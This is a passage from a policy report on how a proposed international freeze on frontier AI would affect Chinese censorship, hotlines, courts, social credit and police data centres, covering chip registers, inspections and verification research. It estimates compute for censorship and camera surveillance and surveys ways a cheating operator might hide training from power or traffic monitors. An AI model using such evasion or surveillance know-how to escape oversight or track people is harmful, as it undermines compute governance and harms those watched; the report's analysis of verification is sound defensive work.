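| Only the 5 percent that earlier filters find doubtful | 10 billion | 1.6 | About 8 |
| 1 billion pictures at 1,000 tokens each | 1 trillion | 160 | About 820 |

Preparing the model takes much less computation. Training it further on ten million labelled posts takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could finish in about a day. This is less than a hundredth of what the draft agreement allows without permission. Four days of screening would use more than that allowance, but the screening would also be legal because the limit applies only to training.

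The draft agreement would still affect censorship through its monitoring of chips. A platform that screened every post on a cluster of 33 H100s, twice the size at which monitoring begins, would be using machines that foreign inspectors could visit. If a company used a language model only for doubtful posts, eight chips might be enough, and it could keep them in a separate room, below the threshold. Baidu sells a version of its software that customers can install on their own servers, which would suit this arrangement. The largest platforms would gain little from separating the chips, because they need large clusters for recommendations and chatbots anyway.

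### What a freeze would do to the censors

Censors would lose the prospect of better models, but the savings they would miss are fairly small. Suppose a platform's software leaves one post in 1,000, or a million posts a day, for a person to decide. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can handle about 960 in eight hours, so the platform needs roughly 1,000 reviewers on duty, or 1,500 with cover for days off. At 4,500 yuan a month each, their wages come to about $1 million a month. A model that halved the number of doubtful posts would save $500,000 a month, which a company the size of Tencent would hardly notice. Smaller firms would feel the cost more. Some improvement would continue without new general models, because companies could still legally retrain their software on reviewers' corrections.

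The ban would also help the censors, because they would not face stronger AI-written material than they do now. A language model can express one forbidden message in thousands of ways, so censors can't rely on word lists and need models that classify text by its meaning. Those models have to improve as language models get better at writing. A freeze would hold both at about their present level, though open-weight models that write fluent Chinese would stay in use.

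The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how companies that started out managing opinion inside China now run campaigns abroad and have begun to use generative AI. The ban would stop their output from improving, as it would everyone else's, so the state would also give up future gains here.

Foreign chatbots probably matter more to the Cyberspace Administration. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, but a block becomes harder to maintain as the blocked product becomes more useful, and engineers, students and officials have reasons to get round it. A ban on frontier AI would stop foreign chatbots from improving. It would also take some pressure off Chinese developers, who must compete with foreign models while meeting political tests that their rivals don't face.

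Chinese state media language in foreign models makes them less of a threat to censorship. A Nature study reported by Fortune (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent. Claude Opus 5 still complied with 83 percent of the China-critical requests in *InfoOps Bench*, so an ordinary foreign model will already write most of the China-critical material that Chinese models refuse.

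A freeze would probably suit the censors slightly better than continued competition. Their current tools can already handle most censorship, and mainly lack up-to-date political judgement, which a larger model would not supply. The advantage would last only while developers abroad also stopped, so the Cyberspace Administration would have its own reason to want the ban strictly enforced in other countries.

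## Courts, hotlines, city platforms and social credit

Local officials in China use AI mostly for routine office work, such as sorting complaints, answering questions about benefits and drafting documents. The government learns a good deal about residents from this work, since a complaint about a noisy neighbour also records who is quarrelling with whom.

### The grid and its reports

Dongcheng, a district in central Beijing, introduced grid management in 2004. Officials divided it into cells of about 10,000 square metres and assigned staff to patrol them. Cities across the country copied the method, and a cell now typically holds a few hundred households.

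A grid worker walks around the cell and uses a phone app to report problems such as a broken street lamp, a blocked fire exit, a parking dispute or an unregistered tenant. A command centre sends each report to the office responsible, and someone later checks that the office has dealt with it. The same worker may bring medicine to a pensioner and monitor a neighbour who has petitioned Beijing.

AI can help with patrols, since cameras and drones can spot a blocked drain or rubbish in a stairwell and report it automatically. It can also help with sorting, since language software can identify "water coming through the ceiling at number 12" as a plumbing problem, rate its urgency and suggest which office should handle it. Neither can replace a good grid worker's knowledge of residents, such as knowing that someone has just lost his job and stopped answering the door.

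### One complaint on the 12345 hotline

Residents can also report problems, such as cold radiators, by calling 12345, the government hotline. Beijing used to have many separate numbers for these calls, but China Daily reports that the city has merged 64 hotline resources into one platform. The platform connects 16 districts, 343 streets and towns, government departments and utility companies.

The operator, who may take 80 to 100 calls a day, writes down the address and the problem in a work order. She then chooses a category from a three-level directory with more than 2,500 entries. The category and the address determine who receives the order, in this case probably the heating company and the street office. They have to contact the caller, repair the fault and report back. The hotline then asks the caller whether the radiators are warm. The Beijing Municipal Government calls this "closed-loop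 management", part of a complaint system it has run since 2019. Beijing also ranks its streets and towns by how many callers they reach, how many problems they solve and how satisfied the callers are. An office therefore has reason to send back an order that belongs to somebody else, and a wrong category can leave the caller without heating for several days.

Researchers have automated this step with fairly old technology. A Chinese study of sorting and dispatch, *基于语义分析的智能分类和自助派单方法研究*, used BERT and ERNIE, small language models that Google and Baidu developed before chatbots became common. The software put more than 84 percent of work orders in the right category and sent more than 75 percent to the right office. Staff would still have to redirect up to a quarter of the orders, so the software is more useful for advising operators than for replacing them.

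Newer systems use large language models. *Citizens' appeals classification using a mixed method* (2025) tested such models on complaints from Yichang, a city in central China. GSMA's *China Unicom*, a telecoms industry page about a state-owned phone company's product, repeats the company's claims that its model fills in work orders, dispatches them and helps operators find answers.

Running such a model takes little computing power. If a city receives 50,000 calls a day and a 70-billion-parameter model processes 2,000 tokens for each, the day's calls take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 could finish them in four hours at the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, or in under a day if it ran five times slower, the allowance used above for censorship.

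Sorted complaints can also give officials early warning of protests. If twenty people call in one week about unpaid wages at the same building site, an official who sees the calls together could either make the employer pay or send the police.

### City brains and DeepSeek in the district office

A city brain is a platform that combines a city's data, such as traffic cameras, sensors and work orders, and passes tasks to the agencies responsible. Alibaba deployed its City Brain in Hangzhou, in eastern China, in 2016, at first mainly to manage traffic. Weber writes that such a platform can also alert the police to a protest, show them where the nearest patrol cars are and suggest responses. This is an illustration, and Weber documents no case of it.

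Ryan and colleagues studied the city brain in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, and concluded that city brains put public services and social control on the same infrastructure. Baidu built part of the Pudong system, but the district had not announced how it used language models. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI in city brains is at an early stage and is mainly useful for handling large amounts of data and prompting quick action, whether after a traffic accident or before a protest grows.

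Language models reached ordinary government offices faster. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, connected DeepSeek-R1 to its systems in early February 2025 to support more than 20,000 civil servants. On 18 February another district, Futian, introduced 70 "AI employees" for 240 kinds of administrative task. These are copies of DeepSeek connected to collections of local documents.

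The results, all self-reported by the local government, sound impressive:

- Documents had the correct format 95 percent of the time, and staff spent 90 percent less time reviewing them.
- The accuracy of handling public service requests rose from 70 to 95 percent.
- Tailoring a service to a particular user took minutes instead of five days.

The article does not explain how officials measured any of these results, and a perfectly formatted document can still describe the wrong policy. The improvement in handling requests is more interesting, but it started from a low 70 percent. BERT and ERNIE had done a similar job with more than 75 percent success, so some of the gain may have been possible without DeepSeek.

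### The guidelines of October 2025

Eight months after the rush to install DeepSeek, the central government issued rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, list 13 tasks that government departments may try:

- In public services, models can answer questions, help with forms and match people or companies with benefits they qualify for.
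- In social governance, they can inspect streets and pipes through cameras and drones, help law-enforcement staff with case files, and predict market risks.
- In offices, they can draft documents, search records, and sort and assign calls and work orders.
- In decision-making, they can help with disaster warnings, emergency response, policy assessment and project reviews.

The thirteen tasks on the list are examples, so a department could presumably propose others. The guidelines give models a "supportive" role and require departments to label model output and warn users about the models' limits. Departments that use models to serve the public must also check the output, but human review is only one of the suggested checks, alongside automatic filters and comparing several models' answers. A department could apparently meet the rule by having one model check another, and the guidelines do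 not name an official who must answer for a mistake.

The security conditions are stricter. Staff may not enter state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models. For common tasks such as answering questions, departments should use only products registered with the internet regulator. They must also keep and audit logs, decide which questions a model should refuse, and defend the model against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make it misbehave.

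Beijing says counties and lower-level governments should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own. It wants provinces to run central platforms, partly to avoid waste and "digital formalism", its term for technology that exists mainly to impress superiors. That term probably describes many of the DeepSeek announcements of early 2025. Counties that follow the rule will depend on a few large provincial installations.

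### Who decides in court

China's courts have used software to make sentencing more consistent since at least 2006, when a district court in Shandong province began doing so. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop a working AI system by 2025. It also said that AI may help judges but may not decide cases, a rule that Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) calls the "principle of assistive trials". The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated this rule in his report to the national legislature in March 2026.

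Judges most routinely use AI to find similar cases. A judge enters the facts, and the software finds past judgments like it by comparing vectors, as face recognition does. A language model can then summarise the results. Courts published almost 11 million judgments online in 2025, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) describes Faxin, the top court's first legal language model of its own, introduced in November 2024.

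Shenzhen's courts have a system that covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to writing the judgment. At first it handled only civil and commercial cases. The judge confirms the key facts, the software prompts her to settle doubtful points, and it then drafts a judgment based on her decision. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reports that preparing a document now takes less than five minutes instead of an hour.

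*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's own figures, which show that Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025. That was 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the average in Guangdong, the surrounding province. The comparison with the province is weak evidence that AI helped, because Shenzhen's 2024 average of 495 cases was already higher than the provincial average for 2025. The 50 percent growth in one year is stronger evidence, but the court gives no comparison with judges who worked without the system.

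The same figures raise doubts about the principle that judges decide cases. A judge working 250 eight-hour days a year had about four hours per case in 2024 and two hours and 40 minutes in 2025. Many of these cases must be simple, and clerks do some of the work, but a judge who has to finish three cases a day has little time to question a well-written draft.

Shanghai's 206 System combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. The party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission ordered it in 2017, and iFlytek built it. The system checks whether the evidence is complete, which could protect a defendant from a careless investigation. It also estimates how dangerous a suspect is, to advise prosecutors on whether to arrest them or grant a suspended sentence. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a person's occupation, assets and credit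 history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but not how the system had reached it or how accurate it was.

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. If their system recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and submit an approval form to a superior, while agreeing takes no extra work. This may matter more than the formal rule that AI only assists, because since 2018 Chinese courts have generally had to accept the sentence that prosecutors recommend for a defendant who pleads guilty. The software's recommendation can therefore become the sentence without anyone breaking that rule.

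Ryan and colleagues argue that meaningful human oversight is "structurally impossible" in a system where the party controls police, prosecutors and courts, and where 99.7 percent of defendants were convicted in 2024. This is probably too strong for a dispute about an unpaid invoice, where neither the party nor the judge may care who wins. It seems right for political cases, but the software adds little to those because the party can decide the verdict without it.

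### Why social credit is not one score

Many people outside China believe that the state uses AI to give every citizen a score for good behaviour. No such national score exists. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, distinguishes four different things:

- blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law;
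- a government-run system of financial credit reports;
- commercial scores from technology companies;
- local schemes that combine rewards and punishments for behaviour.

The commercial scores have probably caused much of the confusion. Ant Financial, a private company affiliated with Alibaba, created Sesame Credit in 2015. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* explains that the score turned shopping habits into a three-digit number because few people had credit records.

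Only 19 of about 330 cities had a local scheme. The brief summarises a study by sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of one of the most extensive schemes, in a north-eastern city of a million people that they call "Meritown". Every adult starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add or subtract points. Residents lost 10 points for not wearing a mask during the pandemic and could earn 100 for helping with disease control. They lose 50 for abusing a family member, which they can regain with 300 hours of volunteering. Residents with the highest grade get perks such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor those with the lowest.

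Officials in Meritown wrote the rules by hand, and much of the information comes from agencies such as the traffic police and from village and neighbourhood staff. The calculation is simple addition, which needs no AI, but the system still exerts control. Although two-thirds of the offences already broke laws or regulations, political offences made up a quarter of the severe category, in which a single act lowers a person's grade. Most of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal.

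Chinese officials have criticised such schemes too. MERICS's *China's social credit score* reports that official media attacked several pilots for restricting legal rights or tracking conduct unrelated to credit, and that many never got started. lcbackerblog's *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025) reproduces the joint party and government policy of March 2025. Under this policy, local authorities may evaluate individuals only as a reference for giving rewards, and may not include private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that reduces someone's rights needs a basis in law or regulations, but local regulations count, so a city can still create that basis itself.

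China has no national social credit law yet. The government published a draft in November 2022, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Companies face more scoring than citizens, with separate ratings for tax, customs and other areas, but the law firm CMS notes that even they have no single overall score. In spring 2026, the central government published a plan to combine the company ratings.

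*Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* describes social credit as increasingly reliant on big data, face recognition and AI to produce scores. This may prove true of companies, whose tax and customs records are plentiful and fairly standard. For individuals, the most important penalties still come from lists. For example, a court can blacklist someone who ignores an order to pay a debt, and that person can then lose the right to buy plane and high-speed train tickets.

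### What a ban would change

Social credit and grid patrols would continue unchanged under the draft agreement. Hotlines, city offices and courts could keep the models they have. Most could also retrain them without permission, but courts come closer to the limits than any other part of local government because they have so much text.

The table applies the formula for training language models, and assumes 3,000 tokens for each legal document.

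| Further training of an existing model | Training FLOP | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a million hotline work orders, three passes | 4 × 10¹⁷ | No permission needed |
| 70 billion parameters, 200,000 legal documents | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed |
| 70 billion parameters, the 11 million judgments published in 2025 | 1.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 70 billion parameters, 100 million judgments | 1.3 × 10²³ | Prohibited |

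Courts could easily avoid the cases in the last two rows by using a smaller model or, as with the police's Telegram archive, by training on a sample. When the law changes, clerks can add the new text to the database the model searches, which requires no training.

Local governments would mainly lose the next stage of clerical automation. The October 2025 guidelines encourage departments to experiment with AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, and to keep replacing their models with better ones. A more capable agent might take the call about the cold radiators, order the repair, press the heating company for a date and close the case without an operator. Another might read a 2,000-page commercial file and draft a judgment reliable enough for a judge to sign without close checking. Existing models can do parts of this, and engineers would go on improving the software around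 them, but reliability over long tasks has mostly come from stronger models.

Most offices would lose little. A city hotline that takes 50,000 calls a day needs about 560 operators if each handles 90, so even a model that took over half of the calls would replace fewer than 300 of them, and the city would still have to fix the problems people call about, such as broken radiators. Courts have more at stake, because Shenzhen's judges have already taken on caseloads that depend on the software, and the system is due to spread to dozens more cities. If caseloads kept growing while the models did not improve, the courts would need more judges or would have to give each case even less time.

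## Chip limits and foreign inspectors in police data centres

Almost all the training that Chinese police, censors and courts do themselves stays below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement would require permission. But the agreement's rules on AI chips apply whatever the chips are used for, so a police data centre that only runs DeepSeek on case files could have to register with an international body and admit foreign inspectors.

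### Which police computers the rules cover

The chip rules apply to covered chip clusters, meaning groups of AI chips that total more than 16 H100-equivalents and either share a site or work together over a network. American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and many Chinese buyers use Huawei's Ascend chips instead.

Scher and colleagues compare chips by multiplying the operations each performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 15,840, so 16 of them score 253,440. Huawei advertises about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second for its CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, or roughly 780 trillion per chip. The older 910B comes in several versions, and 320 trillion is a typical figure.

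| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | Score | Most chips allowed outside a declared facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 trillion | 15,840 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 trillion | About 12,500 | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | About 320 trillion | About 5,100 | 49 |

The draft includes the CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a covered cluster. It is equivalent to about 300 H100s, or about 19 times the limit.

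A county police bureau needs far less. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and a server with eight 910C chips has about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Such a server counts as about six H100s, so the rules would not cover a bureau that ran R1 on one. Three of these servers in one building would exceed the limit, even if they did unrelated jobs, because the definition counts chips that share a site. A county that kept its police, court and hotline servers together could therefore own a covered cluster without planning to.

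The October 2025 guidelines also push counties' work from small servers that the chip rules ignore into large provincial installations that they cover.

Newer police systems also need more chips. Software that only matches faces can run on a single chip. But a city that ran a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on one frame from each of 10,000 cameras every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame, would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the full output of 14 H100s. With the fivefold allowance used above for screening posts, it would need about 70 H100s.

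The limit could also fall. An earlier version of the draft set it at eight H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues say that governments might have to return to that figure. *The Closing Window* considers the possibility that developers learn to train dangerous models across many small, permitted clusters. Governments could reduce the permitted cluster size, which would make the search for chips more intrusive, or cap the memory of unmonitored clusters. A memory cap might affect the county police more, since a server that runs R1 needs a lot of memory even if it is slow.

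### A register of chips within 120 days

Under Article V, each government would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory and send the Coalition Technical Body a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

The technical body would pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing, so American officials would soon have a list of the Chinese police's larger AI installations. The list would show what the police have and where they keep it, whereas procurement notices record only orders. It could also embarrass police buyers, because serial numbers could help American investigators trace any smuggled chips they own. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s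 into China.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, with monitoring added. The many clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into a manageable number of shared facilities, and their owners would use the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. A city police bureau with 70 chips might disagree, because it would have to process surveillance footage in a building where foreign inspectors worked.

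After that, the police would need the technical body's approval to move a chip between sites, and would normally have to ask 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and engineers would need permission to take it apart for spares.

The deadline may be unrealistic for the police. The article allows 120 days for all covered clusters, but under the drafters' timetable, authorities would take about two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Many city police clusters are probably in that range. China could therefore miss the deadline without trying to cheat, and American officials would find it hard to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

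### Continuous checks and the power switch

Article VII would require governments to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. The technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also require operators to declare what their chips were doing, and rerun some of that work to check whether the results matched.

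Repeating the work is the most intrusive of these checks for a police force. To check a bureau's declaration that its chips were used one night to summarise case files, the technical body would need the files and the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check each other's compliance, estimates that storing the data for such checks would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model, but warns that someone might leak the data. It suggests letting owners of small amounts of data simply assert that the data comply with the rules, which might help a county bureau but would be little help to a national ministry.

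If the technical body could not verify that a cluster was obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Officers could still search records and look up number plates, because ordinary database software doesn't need AI chips, but they would lose the language models and much of the new video search until the dispute ended. The draft also allows devices that would let the US-Chinese Executive Council disable chips remotely.

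Few police projects would trigger Article IV's separate duty to disclose training code and data, because few would exceed 10²² FLOP. Training a model on the whole Telegram archive held by the Ministry of Public Security's research institute could exceed it. The technical body's staff could then examine the messages, many of which probably come from people abroad or people in China evading the block on the app. This gives the institute one more reason to train on a small sample instead.

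### Surprise inspections and asylum

Governments could also ask to inspect a site that nobody had declared. Under Article X, the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, and the country concerned would then have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving it during that time. The draft limits these challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country and lets that country reject individual inspectors.

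A challenge inspection could take foreigners to places that Beijing keeps them away from, such as Xinjiang, where C4ADS has found regional government documents on data-centre projects. A large police cluster there would also be open to routine visits, because Article V, on declared facilities, suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

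The article's protection for whistleblowers may worry the security agencies more. Other governments would have to offer asylum, travel documents and a safe route out to anyone who gave credible evidence of a violation, such as a hidden data centre, and to that person's family. China would have to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers and their relatives, including prison and limits on their movement. Any contract forbidding them to speak would be void.

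An engineer who revealed undeclared chips in a police building would qualify. She would also know whom the police were watching and how, and could tell journalists once she was abroad. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents, including a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year and a 1992 programme that gave visas to former Soviet scientists. Chinese officials would probably see these precedents as evidence that the article could be used to recruit their staff. Scher and colleagues also mention paying whistleblowers, but note that some people might see this as paying citizens to betray their countries.

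### Whether street cameras count as a cluster

Read literally, the definition of a covered cluster could include a city's cameras. It applies to AI chips that work together over a network, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes neural processing units, the part of a camera chip that recognises faces. Only chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process count, so cameras with older chips would be exempt.

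Suppose that each camera's chip performs 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is plausible for a recent model. Its score is 4 × 8, or 32, and the limit is 253,440:

253,440 / 32 = 7,920 cameras

A city that used 7,921 such cameras together to follow people from street to street would exceed the limit. The 175 cameras that Yaodu budgeted for would equal about a third of one H100. The 20 million cameras that state television attributed to Skynet in 2017 would equal about 40,000 H100s if they all had such chips, but most cameras of that age have far less capacity.

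The definition has another test, which is total bandwidth above 25 gigabits a second between separate machines. At 4 megabits a second per camera, video from 6,250 cameras reaches that figure.

The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. Their examples of covered clusters are servers and supercomputers. They also want covered chips kept in declared facilities, which is impossible for chips on street poles. The definition refers to "effective" computing capacity, and thousands of cameras have very little of that for training. To train a 7-billion-parameter model, the cameras would have to exchange updates of about 14 gigabytes, and each camera would take nearly eight hours to send one at 4 megabits a second. The model also would not fit in a camera's memory.

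The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, where negotiators could exclude any chip below a minimum speed. A camera chip has about 0.2 percent of an H100's capacity, so even a low minimum would exclude it. American negotiators should want this exclusion too, because the current wording could also cover American doorbell cameras. Until it is added, either government could read the wording literally and accuse the other of hiding a cluster.

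Negotiators would find it harder to argue that the definition should leave out the "AI PCs" that analyse video from older cameras, because these machines are faster and work together over a network.

### What China could get in return

Article VII of the draft offers the security agencies some relief by letting the technical body treat sensitive sites differently, with more automatic monitoring, less access for foreigners and stricter security for the inspectors who do enter. Scher and colleagues mention armies and intelligence agencies as likely to benefit, and the Ministry of Public Security would surely ask for the same treatment. They warn that other countries might consider such exceptions unfair.

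Limits on bandwidth could replace some of the monitoring by inspectors. Large-scale training requires very fast connections because groups of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model. During inference, each group can answer questions on its own and exchanges little data with the others. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups, which would make large training runs impractical but still let police officers query a language model. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this would work less well if developers got better at training over slow connections.

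Video would complicate the limit. Ten thousand cameras sending 4 megabits a second each would need a 40-gigabit link into the data centre, enough to look suspicious. Inspectors could allow fast traffic only into the data centre, since training needs fast traffic in both directions.

China's strongest protection is its seat on the Executive Council, which would let it block any challenge inspection on its own territory and veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a decision that police chips must be switched off. But the United States would have the same veto and could refuse the lighter checks that the Chinese police wanted.

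A veto would also leave American suspicions unresolved. Under Article XII, a country with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement could act without the council's approval. It would normally begin with sanctions, but as a last resort it could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips. A police ministry that kept inspectors out of a large data centre would therefore risk an attack on it. The ministry would have good reason to admit inspectors to ordinary sites and save the veto for the few it considered most secret.

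These concessions would probably persuade the ministry to tolerate some form of monitoring, but the ministry would not be satisfied. Automatic checks could keep inspectors away from case files, and bandwidth limits would not affect most police uses. However, American officials could still learn from the register where the larger clusters were, and China could not veto another country's decision to give asylum to a police engineer. The army might find the terms easier to accept, because much of what it wants to hide is inside the machines, while the police also worry about what their staff would say abroad.

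### Controls on running models

Inspectors would use the checks described so far mainly to determine whether chips are training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues warn that this would not be enough once developers had built a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Developers could use it to search for more efficient ways to train AI, then build more powerful systems without exceeding the cap. Governments would then have to control inference too.

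In his talk, Scher called this "a much harder problem". Inspectors enforcing a ban on training and research can keep track of a fairly small number of human researchers. If AI systems do the research, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is running one for that purpose. Chips running a language model to develop a better training method may look much like chips running one to summarise a burglary case. To tell them apart, inspectors might need to read what users typed, or install software that reads it. At a police data centre, that would include officers' questions about suspects, informants and dissidents.

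In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited forecasts whose median dates for automated AI research fell between 2028 and 2033. The July 2026 letter from employees of frontier companies suggests it could come sooner. The signatories can see models that outsiders can't, so outsiders can't check how far the automation has gone. Even so, by late 2026 it would be imprudent to write an agreement that assumed inference was harmless.

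Inspectors would still have to check police clusters that ran only an old model such as DeepSeek-R1, because the same chips could run a stronger model.

Negotiators might therefore control which models a cluster runs without inspecting the questions officers ask. An agreement could list older models as safe and require proof that a cluster was using one of them. Each time a bureau trained its copy on new police reports, the parameters would change and inspectors would need some way to recognise the new version. The ministry would surely prefer this inconvenience to letting foreigners read its queries.

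Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder and more expensive, and perhaps impossible, the longer AI improves before an agreement. An early agreement would probably be less intrusive for the Chinese police than a late one.

### Checking compliance without reading the data

Several research groups are trying to design checks that reveal whether a cluster follows the rules and very little else. Some of these checks measure the electricity that chips use. Every operation takes energy, so a power reading limits how much computing could have taken place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a formula for the most computing that a cheating operator could hide from such a reading. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the computing on a cluster of 1,000 H100s, the remaining 5 percent would equal 50 chips, enough to reach 10²² FLOP in under two and a half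 days.

Power readings can also help show what kind of work the chips were doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) includes 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings of an Nvidia H200 chip, each five seconds long. They cover 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current flowing into a chip with what its operator has declared, and includes recordings of training hidden among ordinary requests to a model. Each study used only one type of Nvidia chip, so inspectors would need new recordings for Huawei chips.

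Sensors outside the chip suit two governments that distrust each other, because the readings don't pass through the operator's hardware or software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses data that the chips report about themselves. It presents its classifier as the most robust so far and as a way to protect the privacy of law-abiding operators. This method would be cheaper to install, but the police would own the chips that produced the data, and Scher considers current chips too insecure to rely on against a determined government.

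Sensors carry a risk for the police too. Researchers have worked out the structure of a neural network from a graphics chip's magnetic signals. A ministry would want proof that an inspector's sensor could not do the same, perhaps through a limit on how often it takes readings.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside. A device copies the traffic and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep only the hashes. Later they can pick one and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the hash and that the work was legal. A gateway on the cables would also block attempts to smuggle out results, for instance through the timing of messages. The aim is to make hidden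 work useless by preventing anyone from getting its results out.

The design needs no processor that both governments trust, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. For a video system, however, the operator would have to keep exact copies of everything that might be checked. The 10,000 cameras in the example above would send about 430 terabytes a day. Police already store a lot of video, but any they compressed again to save space would no longer match the hash.

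Other designs rely on special hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected part of a processor and lets outsiders check which model and instructions it uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that could test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner. Such a device could show that a police model had no dangerous abilities without exposing how it identifies suspects. But Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American processor with police files, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese one.

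Cryptography can reduce the need for trust in hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to prove that a particular model produced an answer. The proof takes milliseconds, while earlier methods took minutes. The method relies on the observation that models which give sufficiently different answers also differ in their internal calculations. Inspectors could use it to check that a police cluster had used an approved model for a given request, but not that the cluster's other chips were idle.

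*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. Its system divides a model into blocks of layers, records the values that pass between them during training and shares hashes of those records. An outsider can later choose a part of the run to check. If negotiators accepted this in place of Article IV's full disclosure, a ministry training a larger model could reveal only samples of its footage, though these might still contain people's faces.

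These tools are early research, and none would be ready for police data centres within 120 days. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years to develop, and longer to install. Until then, they think, most covered clusters would have to be monitored continuously on site or switched off.

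## What stronger models would add to control, and what a freeze would preserve

Registers and inspections would be a nuisance to the Chinese police, but how much the freeze itself would hamper them depends on how much AI adds to their control of the population. Researchers have measured this mainly for tools from the 2000s and 2010s, which a ban would leave in place.

### Face recognition and protest

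*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether face recognition helps Chinese officials prevent protest, and whether police contracts in turn help AI companies innovate. It combines 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events in news reports, with about 28,000 contracts that security agencies signed with face recognition companies between 2013 and 2019. It compares prefectures (the level of government between a province and a county) quarter by quarter.

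Local police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. An increase of about 18 episodes in a quarter, or one standard deviation, was associated with about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

A booming city might have both more protests and more contracts without one causing the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked separately at unrest they could trace to the weather, since thunder or heavy rain can decide whether people gather on a given day. The effect of this unrest was larger, at about 1.3 contracts.

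It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more face recognition. Without its controls, their equation is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is the number of face recognition contracts the police had already signed, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. A negative c means that the technology weakens the link between weather and unrest. The estimates were about 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition than average had about a quarter less weather-related unrest. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without the software did not reduce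 unrest. Similar purchases by hospitals, schools and state banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use rather than a city's wealth or interest in technology.

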